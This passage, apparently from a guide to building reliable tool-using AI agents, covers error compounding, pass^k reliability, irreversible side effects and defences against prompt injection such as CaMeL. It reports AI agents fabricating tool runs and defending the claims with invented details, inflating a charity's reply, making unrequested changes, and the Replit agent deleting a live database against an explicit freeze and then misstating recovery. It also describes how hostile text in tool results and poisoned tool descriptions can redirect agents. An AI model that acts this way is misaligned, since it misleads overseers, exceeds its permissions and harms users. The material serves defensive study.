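A separate forecasting test suggests that search doesn't generally make stronger models' probability estimates worse. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, estimate the probability of 150 real events at five points in time, with and without web search. They scored the estimates by their squared distance from the outcome, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Search improved every model's overall score, though it worsened the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. On political questions, GPT-5.2 was almost as accurate as a prediction market when it worked without search, but much less accurate with search. The score reflects both accuracy and calibration, so better-informed models can score better even if they are still overconfident. The result therefore doesn't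 refute the pilot study, but it is a reason not to switch search off to limit a model's confidence.

Rewarding calibration during training works better than not rewarding it, provided the reward has the right form. One existing method gives a correct answer 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong answer −q², where q is the stated confidence. Any answer with zero confidence then earns 0, whether it is right or wrong, so a model can avoid any penalty by giving up and stating zero confidence. When Xuan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter search agent this way, its accuracy on Natural Questions was 22.3%, compared with 43.1% after ordinary training.

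Their own version separates the two cases:

- A correct answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²).
- A wrong answer earns −β₂q².

Here β₁ and β₂ are positive numbers that set how much confidence affects the reward. A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so a correct answer always earns more. Accuracy rose to 45.5%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.528 to 0.303. For the agent with the code interpreter, a similar reward reduced the gap on AIME 2024 from 0.692 to 0.573, which is still large. All the trained models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

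### Claims about calls that never ran

A model can write "I ran the code and it returned 434.31" whether or not any code ran. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), by the research lab Transluce, gives an early detailed account of this. Transluce questioned an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code, but it still claimed to have run Python programs. When users challenged the model, it often defended the claim by inventing more details. In one conversation, it claimed to have run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers over.

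Transluce proposed several explanations. Training that rewards a correct final answer doesn't penalize a false account of how the model reached it. The software also dropped the model's hidden reasoning from the context after each turn. When a user asked how the model had found a number, the context no longer contained that reasoning, so the model produced a plausible account instead.

Sometimes the model tries to make the call but fails. In Kraishan's study, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls into its ordinary messages in an average of 1.8 turns per run. The harness didn't recognize them, so nothing ran. A person who read only the message could easily mistake such text for a real call. A harness can search messages for such text and return an error. The fault tests showed that agents rarely overlook errors.

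Rates from one test don't transfer well to another, because the definitions differ. For instance, ToolFailBench's low fabrication rates cover only runs in which the model called a tool.

Invented details can also accumulate as agents pass reports to each other. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* follows a group of agents that emailed charities about a web tool. One charity, Heifer, replied that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Over dozens of emails, this grew into claims that Heifer found the tool valuable and that its senior director had tested it. Sonnet told another charity that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, when another agent, o3, had done so. Agents that read the summary instead of Heifer's email had no way to notice the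 error. It is safer to pass on the original result along with any summary.

The harness records every call, so software can check whether a search or calculation claimed in the final answer has a matching call. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested rules of this kind on agents that extract values from technical datasheets. The researchers withheld the tools for navigating or cross-checking a document and then supplied a correct-looking value, so every run reached a good answer by a bad process. The rules flagged all 32 such runs with GPT-5.1 and all 21 with Qwen3.6-27B.

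The test guaranteed those perfect scores, because the missing tools were exactly the ones the rules check for. The rules check only that a call was made, so an agent that opens the wrong datasheet still passes. For Halden, a rule that requires a query before any count would block an invented 7, but it would allow a count of 2 from a query about Halden Press. To catch that error, the harness has to compare the company in the call with the company in the answer.

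## Carrying out tasks that need many calls

Counting a company's subsidiaries takes one query, but paying a month's invoices can take dozens of calls, because the agent has to find each invoice, match it to an order, look up the supplier's account and send the money. A longer task has more chances for error, and some of these calls can't be undone.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If a single error ruins the task, the agent completes it with probability pⁿ. At 95% a step, it completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

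Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the length H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln s / ln p.

For a success rate of 50%, the task length H is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A model that scores 99.9% on single steps can therefore handle tasks ten times as long as one that scores 99%, even though the two scores look almost equally good.

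Checking each step helps a lot. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the errors, raises no false alarms and allows one retry. The agent gets 95% of steps right at once. Another 4% go back for a retry, which succeeds 95% of the time, so the accuracy per step is

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988.

Over 20 steps, this gives a success rate of about 79%.

Most of the remaining failures are errors that the checker missed, so more retries add little. Even with unlimited retries, the success rate would reach only 81%. A checker that caught 95% of the errors would raise the rate to 91% with a single retry.

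### Errors with a common cause

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. Suppose a Canadian supplier sends twenty invoices with amounts like "$4,200", and the agent assumes they are in US dollars. All twenty payments will be too large. A checker that compares each payment with the figure on the invoice will miss the error because the numbers match, and a retry will repeat it because the wrong currency is already in the context.

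If the agent misreads the currency in 5% of runs and makes no other errors, it still gets 95% of its steps right on average, as before. But it completes 95% of its 20-step tasks instead of 36%, because all the errors fall in the same few runs. The checker and the retry don't raise that completion rate. We therefore can't predict how often an agent will complete a task from its accuracy per step unless we also know how its errors cluster.

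One error can also make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a very simple task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and in each turn the model had to look up one word's number and add it to a running total. The larger models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, had fewer than half of its runs entirely right by turn 15.

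To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the context lowered accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, and it occurred in larger models too.

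Models that reason before answering didn't show self-conditioning. In a related test of how many steps a model could carry out in one turn, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. These are 2025 models, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for today's flagship models. It is still a reason to be careful with fast models that answer without reasoning. When one of these fails a step, it may help to retry from a clean context instead of keeping the failed attempts in the context.

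Long contexts also reduce agents' performance on realistic tasks. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks. When the same tasks came within a longer history of interaction, the success rate fell below 10%, mostly because the agents lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops.

### Succeeding every time

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it will succeed again at a task it has completed once. If two agents both average 90%, one might succeed 90% of the time on every task, while the other always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

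| Agent | Average success | All eight attempts succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails occasionally on every task | 90% | 43% | Almost 100% |
| Always fails on the same tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The agent with predictable failures is easier to use because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it, while the other agent needs a check after every run.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced the measure in the third column, called pass^k: the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. To estimate it, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and computes the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

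pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks,

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. A task with six successes in eight runs has a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%. The measure in the last column, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to help the customer while following a company's policy. Software then compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its average chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task (pass^8) was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so GPT-4o was much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

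### Repeated runs with newer models

Leading models now often exceed 80% on τ-bench's older tasks, according to *τ-knowledge*, a page by Sierra, the company behind the benchmark. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) adds harder tasks set in a bank, where the agent has to find the rules in about 700 documents. These tasks take 9.5 tool calls on average and as many as 33.

In March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of these tasks in one attempt and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. Giving agents the right documents raised the best single-attempt score only to about 40%, so finding the rules was just part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. Single-attempt scores have risen since then, and Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* ranking with 51.3%.

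*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, Thinkingbox, with 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance, banking and office support. Each model attempted every task 20 times, each time with a fresh copy of the database.

| Model | Average success (%) | Tasks passed all 20 times (%) | Tasks never passed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 | 20.9 |
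| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 25.2 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 45.6 | 29.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 13.4 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 7.5 | 10.7 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus 5 has nearly twice as many tasks that it passes every time and more than twice as many that it never passes. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 differ in the same way, but more strongly.

The percentages in the last two columns come from the paper's counts of tasks. The paper's own pass^20 figures are higher for some models (30.6% for GPT-5.4) because they are calculated by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts then counts as 36% reliable instead of zero.

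Some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated customers. An automatic audit flagged 10.4% of the customers' follow-up messages in GPT-5.4's conversations as contradictory or unsupported, compared with 1.7% in Opus 5's. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of such flags, so the true figures are probably lower. The benchmark also counts connection errors and other system faults as failures by the agent.

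Failures can be concentrated in a few tasks. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra operated a computer on 50 tasks, five times each. It got full credit every time on 40 tasks, never on five, and sometimes on the other five. In total, 217 of the 250 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that same 87% chance of success, only about 25 tasks would have been expected to succeed all five times.

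The same model was much less consistent on financial audits. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports a success rate of 44% for one attempt and a pass^8 of 13%, compared with 69% and 44% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Astra was more consistent on programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), earning full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 still succeeded at least once on more tasks (47 against 36). Consistency evidently depends on the kind of work as well as the model, so developers have to measure it on their own tasks.

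Small models' scores tend to fall the most when they must succeed on every attempt. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran models five times on 467 long workflows in which later calls depend on earlier ones. The models each solved between 85.4% and 92.3% of the tasks at least once, but between 42.2% and 86.1% all five times. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by 26.3 points when it had to succeed every time, while the leading models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 points.

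Comparing average scores across reruns of a benchmark would not show whether an agent passes the same tasks each time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), repeating the tasks changed each model's average score by 0.03 or less, because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. Only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passed every time.

Even an agent that always succeeds may take different steps each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures the consistency of an agent's actions and costs separately from the consistency of its results. An auditor approving a payment procedure needs the agent to follow the same steps every month, and whoever pays for the agent needs to know roughly what a run will cost.

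### Calls that change things

The state of a system is what it holds at a given moment, such as the orders in a database or the money in an account. A call that changes the state has a side effect. An agent that looks up the wrong invoice can look again, but that won't recover the money if it has already paid the wrong one.

This makes pass@k misleading for such tasks. Kimi K3 passed 93.9% of the Thinkingbox tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but the researchers reset the database before each one. A real company would have to find the successful attempt and undo the damage from all the others.

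Retrying can be harmful even if the agent has made no mistake. Suppose it pays an invoice of 4,200 dollars:

1. The model writes a call to `pay_invoice`, and the harness sends it to the bank.
2. The bank transfers the money.
3. The connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives, so the harness reports a timeout.
4. The model sees an error, writes the same call again, and the bank pays a second time.

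A timeout shows only that no answer arrived. The call may have failed, succeeded or still be in progress.

Agents also make changes that nobody asked for. Li and colleagues analysed 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and found an unintended extra change in 43.3% of them. Sierra describes models that correctly ordered a replacement card and then filed a fraud dispute without the customer's permission.

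These failures can look like successes. In 67.2% of Li and colleagues' failed attempts, the agent had changed something, the last tool result showed no error, and the conversation ended normally. The 12 models include some weak ones, so the share may differ for the best agents. Still, a harness that checks only the closing message would miss most of these failures. Catching them requires comparing the records before and after the run, and specifying which changes were supposed to happen.

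### Preventing and undoing damage

Software engineers have dealt with lost confirmations and half-finished changes for decades, and their methods work for agents too:

| Method | What it does for the invoices | What it costs | What it can't do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry run | Lists all twenty payments without sending them | Developers must build a preview into each tool | Guarantee that nothing changes before the real run |
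| Transaction | Records all twenty payments in the company's books, or none if one entry fails | Other users may have to wait for locked records | Cancel a bank transfer or an email |
| Idempotent call | Makes a repeated payment request harmless | The bank must store each request's key and result | Stop a payment of the wrong amount |
| Checkpoint | Restores the books to a saved copy | Storage, and any work that others have done since the copy | Return money that has left the account |
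| Approval | Has a person confirm the payments first | Waiting time and attention | Catch an error that the person overlooks |

An idempotent call has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. Setting an order's status to "cancelled" is naturally idempotent, but adding 100 dollars to an account isn't. The harness can make payments idempotent by attaching a unique key to each one. If the bank receives a key it has already processed, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The harness should create the key and reuse it for every retry, because if the model wrote a new key each time, the bank would treat the retry as a new payment.

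When a task involves several systems, one transaction usually can't cover them all. To undo a step, the agent needs a second action that offsets it, such as requesting a refund. That action can also fail, and it may incur a fee or annoy a supplier.

Approving every call separately is slow. If a manager spends half a minute on each of twenty payments, the batch takes ten minutes, and by the last few the manager may be clicking without reading. Combining approval with a dry run is usually better, because the manager sees one list with each supplier, amount and currency. An entry of "USD 4,200" next to a Canadian supplier would reveal the misread currency before any money moved, which neither the step-by-step checker nor a retry could do.

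### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. He reported in public posts that the agent had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no changes without his permission. The agent then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

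The model ran a destructive command against an explicit instruction and made a false statement about recovery. But the command could reach real data only because the agent's development work wasn't separated from the live database. The freeze was also just text in the conversation. A harness that gave the agent read-only access during the freeze would have blocked the deletion whatever the model wrote.

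Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied publicly that the deletion should never have been possible. He said the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, a fix that doesn't depend on the model behaving better.

The agent also said that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because models can invent explanations of their own actions, as Transluce found with o3. The commands in the trace and the permissions on the database are better evidence.

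An incident like this shows that a failure is possible and which safeguard was missing, but not how often such failures happen. Ten reported deletions could come from ten thousand runs or ten million. Dramatic cases attract attention, but a company may never disclose or even notice a wrong refund. A survey of developers would also miss the failures they don't know about. Estimating a rate requires usage records that include uneventful runs, along with a check of what each run actually changed.

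A clean record in testing is also weaker evidence than it may seem. An agent that deletes something it shouldn't in 1% of its runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test runs without doing so.

### Recovering automatically

On average across the models, 79.9% of failed attempts in Thinkingbox contained a problem that the agent could have seen: a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup from which it didn't recover. For Claude Opus 5, the figure was 96.4%. Li and colleagues checked for this kind of failure before any other, so they counted attempts with several faults in this group even when the tool error wasn't what made the task fail. Agents notice errors most of the time, but that isn't enough to repair them.

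The harness can take over part of the repair. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) built a harness that identifies the kind of failure and picks a matching response. It waits and retries after a timeout, corrects the inputs if the tool rejects them, and fetches new data if the old data is stale. When it reaches its limit on attempts, it stops or asks a person for help.

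They compared this with repeating the failed step and with planning the whole task again. The test used 100 invented tasks and simulated tools that failed on purpose, with no language model involved. The table gives the share of tasks completed, in percent, by the number of recovery attempts allowed:

| Method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched response | 94.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
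| Plan again | 88.2 | 94.3 | 97.8 | 99.3 |
| Repeat the step | 85.3 | 93.8 | 96.7 | 99.2 |

Matching the response to the failure helps most when there are few attempts. With five attempts, simply retrying does almost as well and needs much less software. The test also favours the matched responses, because the researchers designed them for the same kinds of failure they then introduced.

In another part of the study, tools returned plausible wrong results without an error message. The methods with no verifier passed on wrong answers in 13.2% to 17.6% of runs. Adding a verifier reduced this to zero but raised the average number of calls per task from 1.74 to 3.12. The zero rate applies only to the errors planted in this study. The detector in *Outcome Monitors* caught fewer than half of the faults copied from real production incidents.

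None of the methods whose results ranged from 13.2% to 17.6% could detect a silent error, so the differences between them probably came from chance in which faults each one met. That 4.4-point spread is about as large as the matched responses' lead over simple repetition in the study's main test (98.8% against 94.5%), so the 8.7-point lead with a single attempt is more convincing.

In a small test with a live model, all three methods ultimately succeeded in all 30 of their runs. Without the verifier, one run in 30 failed, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

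The tools that Suresh Babu and Agrawal list mostly look things up or calculate, so repeating a call could do little harm. For purchases, account changes and messages, they recommend recovering more cautiously, by checking that a repeated call is safe and possibly asking a person to confirm it. After the timed-out payment, for example, the harness should first use the payment's key to check with the bank whether the payment went through. If it did, the harness records it and moves on. If the bank has no record of the payment, the harness can resend the request with the same key. If the bank can't confirm either way, the harness should stop and leave the decision to a person.

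## Protecting the agent from hostile text in tool results

An agent that pays invoices reads text that its user didn't write, such as supplier emails, PDF files and database notes. Anyone who can add text to these sources can try to influence the agent's next tool call. Prompt injection is text in these sources that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Unlike an accidental error in a tool result, it comes from someone who wants the agent to do a particular thing.

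This is possible because the harness puts the developer's instructions, the user's request and every tool result into one context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that the model processes all of it as a single stream of tokens, with no separation between instructions and data. The harness can put markers around a tool result, but the markers are also tokens, and the model may still act on the text between them.

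Hostile text can lead a chatbot to write a bad answer, but an agent misled by the same text may make a bad tool call with its user's permissions. For example, it could send a bank a valid payment request from the company's own account.

### Where hostile text gets in

Hostile text can come from web pages, emails, shared files, code repositories and any database field that outsiders can fill in, such as a customer's comments. A deterministic tool gives no protection by itself. If someone has planted hostile text in a supplier's record, the query program returns it unchanged every time it reads that record.

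Tool descriptions from third parties are easier to overlook. A developer who connects an outside server, for instance through the Model Context Protocol, lets the server's operator write part of the agent's context. The harness usually adds tool descriptions before the model makes any call, so a hostile description can affect how the model uses other tools, even if the model never calls the tool described. The operator can also change a description after the developer has approved it. To guard against this, a harness can store the approved text and refuse to load a changed version until someone reviews it.

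### Comparing the defences

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, tests agents in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office systems. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and places hostile text in a tool result that the agent will read while doing the task. The current version has 949 pairs, according to *SecOPD* (2026). Software checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal, since both can happen in the same run.

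AgentDojo's standard attack always uses the same wording, so a defence can score well just by recognizing that wording. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, added an attacker that adapts. A language model rewrites the hostile text over six rounds, knowing how often each version worked but not which defence the agent uses. They tested ten defences, including these:

- Reminder puts a sentence before each tool result that tells the model not to follow instructions in it.
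- PIGuard scores each sentence of a result with a small classifier and deletes the suspicious ones.
- DataFilter has a language model remove hostile instructions from each result.
- Progent limits the agent's calls to those allowed by a policy, which a language model derives from the user's request.
- ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive value, such as an account number, came from untrusted content and not from the user.
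- CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before it reads any results and tracks where each value came from.

The table gives results for two of the five models, in percent. "Tasks" is the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack. The other columns give the share of the 389 pairs in which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks | Fixed attack | Adapted attack | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
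| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 | 77.2 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| Reminder | 68.4 | 39.3 | 40.4 | 80.7 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| PIGuard | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| DataFilter | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 | 71.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Progent | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 73.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| ROPE | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 66.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| CaMeL | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written text. A real attacker could use whichever version worked better, so it is safer to rely on the higher figure.

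The PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but only about halved the success rate of the adapted attack. It also cut task completion by a third, because it deleted sentences the agent needed. Retraining the filter on the new attacks would help for a while, but the attacker could adapt again.

**Training.** With no defence, the adapted attack worked on GPT-4o-mini 52.4% of the time, on GPT-5.4-mini 8.7% and on Claude Haiku 4.5 1.8%. Developers can train a model to give the user's messages priority over text in tool results, and such training probably explains some of this difference. It can also damage unrelated abilities. *SecOPD*, which proposes such a training method, includes an audit of 46 maths problems that a model got right before the training and wrong after it. In 20 of them, the model switched to an unrelated problem in its final answer.

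Under the principle of **least privilege**, an agent should have only the tools and permissions its task requires. An agent that only summarizes invoices doesn't need a payment tool. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reanalyses AgentDojo runs in which a model chose the relevant tools from the task description before the agent started. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.7% to 6.5%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. These runs used a 2024 model and a fixed attack, so the result may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

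Least privilege can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs. The invoice agent must be able to make payments, so an attacker only has to change the account number. Strict limits can also block legitimate work when a task is hard to predict. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%.

**User confirmation.** A person can catch a changed account number if the harness shows it before the payment. The harness should copy the number from the call itself, because a misled model might describe the payment wrongly. To keep requests few enough that people still read them, Tallam and Miller (2025) suggest three levels of checking in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. The agent could read open data after a basic check, but it would need a quick confirmation to change something in the user's own files using untrusted data, and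 stronger approval for emails and payments. This seems sensible, but Tallam and Miller work for a security company and didn't test the scheme on users.

### CaMeL, step by step

Filters and training depend on a model recognizing hostile text. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, instead uses ordinary code to limit what the text can do. It needs two language models, a planner that never sees the content of untrusted tool results and a reader that sees that content but can't call tools.

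Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts work together. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the message "Meeting at 3pm", using the email address that he posted in a team channel:

1. The planner reads the request and writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program gets the channel's messages, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
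2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the channel's messages with labels that record where they came from and who may read them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to the reader, which must return an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address and labels it as coming from the channel.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool. This is a small function that examines the call, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

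A hostile instruction in the channel to delete a file has no effect, because no line of the plan deletes files. But hostile text could still make the reader return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the plan would then run as written with the wrong recipient.

Only the policy can stop this. A policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks both the attacker's address and Bob's real one, because both come from the same channel. The labels record where a value came from but don't show whether it is right. To complete the task safely, the harness has to ask the user to confirm the address or look it up in a trusted directory.

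### What CaMeL guarantees

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity means that the plan alone determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Separating the planner from untrusted data guarantees this. Data-flow security means that an attacker can't use untrusted data to manipulate the values in those calls or the conditions that determine which branch of the plan runs. CaMeL relies on its labels and policies for this.

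*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formally states the second guarantee, that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that passes a test for being trusted. In its example, the policy for sending email requires a trusted subject and body but accepts an untrusted recipient, so hostile text can't change the subject or body but can change who receives the email. Like a proof checker's guarantee, this one covers only what someone wrote into the specification.

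The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- **The user's request is safe.** If a user pastes hostile text into the request, it goes straight to the planner.
- **The trusted tools deserve that trust.** CaMeL treats the output of some tools as trusted. The planner also has to know what each tool does, so a hostile third-party description could reach it.
- **The policies are right.** Someone has to write and maintain one for each tool, which Tallam and Miller expect to be difficult in a company with hundreds of them.
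- **Nobody can learn secrets indirectly.** If a program repeats a harmless request once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

CaMeL also doesn't check the final answer for hostile text. A summary of a document could repeat a planted instruction, and the user might follow it.

Because the plan exists before any call runs, other software can check it first. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT translates the plan into a model of every path it could take and checks each path against rules such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network". If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path and can repair the plan. The translation lets each loop repeat any number of times, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans to catch the unsafe ones.

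### Tasks that CaMeL loses

CaMeL can't handle a request such as "do everything on my to-do list" if the list is untrusted, because the planner would have to read the list to know which calls to include. These requests are also the most dangerous for agents that rely on filters. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the adapted attack succeeded on 54.2% of the pairs in which the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 17.3% when the request specified everything. The 54.2% figure comes from only 24 pairs, but the undefended agents showed a similar pattern. Users can reduce the risk by naming the action, the recipient and the amount themselves, whatever defence the agent uses.

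Sources differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent, and Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67%. Ma and colleagues measured large drops with all five models they tested, including from 89.5% to 38.6% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash and from 70.2% to 40.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

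Different models and tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office tasks. Some of them also developed ROPE, a competing defence that lost fewer tasks in the same test. But they used the CaMeL researchers' code and policies, and the losses were large, so a developer should expect a substantial loss unless tests on their own tasks show otherwise.

The loss is also large when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner has to prepare for pop-ups and error messages it can't see. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such tasks, without its data-flow policies. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. They report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. With one attempt, the system solved 31 of the same 109 tasks, or 28%.

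Misleading content on a web page could still make the agent take the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but attacks got past both.

### What a low attack rate means

With GPT-5.4-mini, the adapted attack succeeded 2.1% of the time against the one-sentence reminder and 1.8% against CaMeL, but the agent completed far more tasks with the reminder. For low-risk work, the reminder may well be the better choice. However, better-worded hostile text could succeed more often against the reminder, whereas no wording can add a call to a CaMeL plan. All seven attacks that succeeded against CaMeL here were in the travel tasks, and some may have changed what the agent recommended without needing a forbidden call.

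The attacker in AutoDojo was also fairly weak, with six rounds and no knowledge of the defence. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with full knowledge and ample resources succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the prompting and filtering defences they tried. That study didn't test designs like CaMeL. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always find a way past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. No experiment can prove this, but the results so far give little reason to doubt it.

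An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it does very little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), some trials had no successful attacks, but the traces showed the agent often put off financial actions when details were missing. AgentDyn's developers tested CaMeL and reported that no attack succeeded with any model, but the agents didn't complete any of the user's tasks. CaMeL needs policies written for each set of tools, which is why Ma and colleagues left it out of their AgentDyn tests. An attack success rate is therefore informative only alongside the same agent's task completion rate.

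Defences are harder to tune in advance to tests with human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably safer.

Even a 0.5% success rate is a serious risk if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and may reuse a method that worked.

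Newer models face similar tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a recurring public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. Participants try to make agents leak private data, destroy files or send money during realistic tasks. An attack success rate from such a competition isn't comparable with one from AgentDojo's fixed attack, even for the same model. To interpret either rate, a reader needs to know how many tries the attackers had, what they could see and whether they could adapt to the defence.

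## Deciding how far to trust a finished result

An agent that resists every attack can still give a wrong answer, and the wording rarely reveals the error. The swapped digits, the reversed roster rule and the count for the wrong company all led to answers that read normally. A reviewer has to work through the trace to find such errors, and a developer needs to know how often they occur before anyone relies on the agent.

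### Reviewing one answer

Suppose an agent has answered, "Halden Group owns 7 subsidiaries, most of them in shipping." A reviewer can check this in six steps:

1. Open the harness's log and set aside the agent's own account of what it did.
2. Confirm that the call ran. The log should contain both a query and a returned result. If it doesn't, the 7 came from the model.
3. Compare the call's inputs with the request. The query should use the code for Halden Group, not Halden Press, and the relation should run from subsidiary to owner.
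4. Write down what the output establishes, before rereading the answer. Here it is, "On 1 October, the graph listed seven companies that Halden Group owned directly."
5. Compare that sentence with the answer. Nothing in the output supports "most of them in shipping", and "owns 7" claims more than an incomplete graph can show.
6. If a mistake would be costly, check the answer another way. The same query would return 7 again, but Halden's annual report lists ten subsidiaries.

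For a run with forty calls, the reviewer can check only the calls behind each claim in the answer, plus every call that changed something. The log has to contain enough detail for this. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists the tool, its schema, the input values, the result and the later steps that used the result. The last item is the hardest to record, because a model doesn't mark which tool result a sentence came from.

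The agent's closing message is a poor substitute for the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two in 5,851 real coding sessions with 355,942 tool calls. The message referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Neither figure depended on whether the work later needed human correction.

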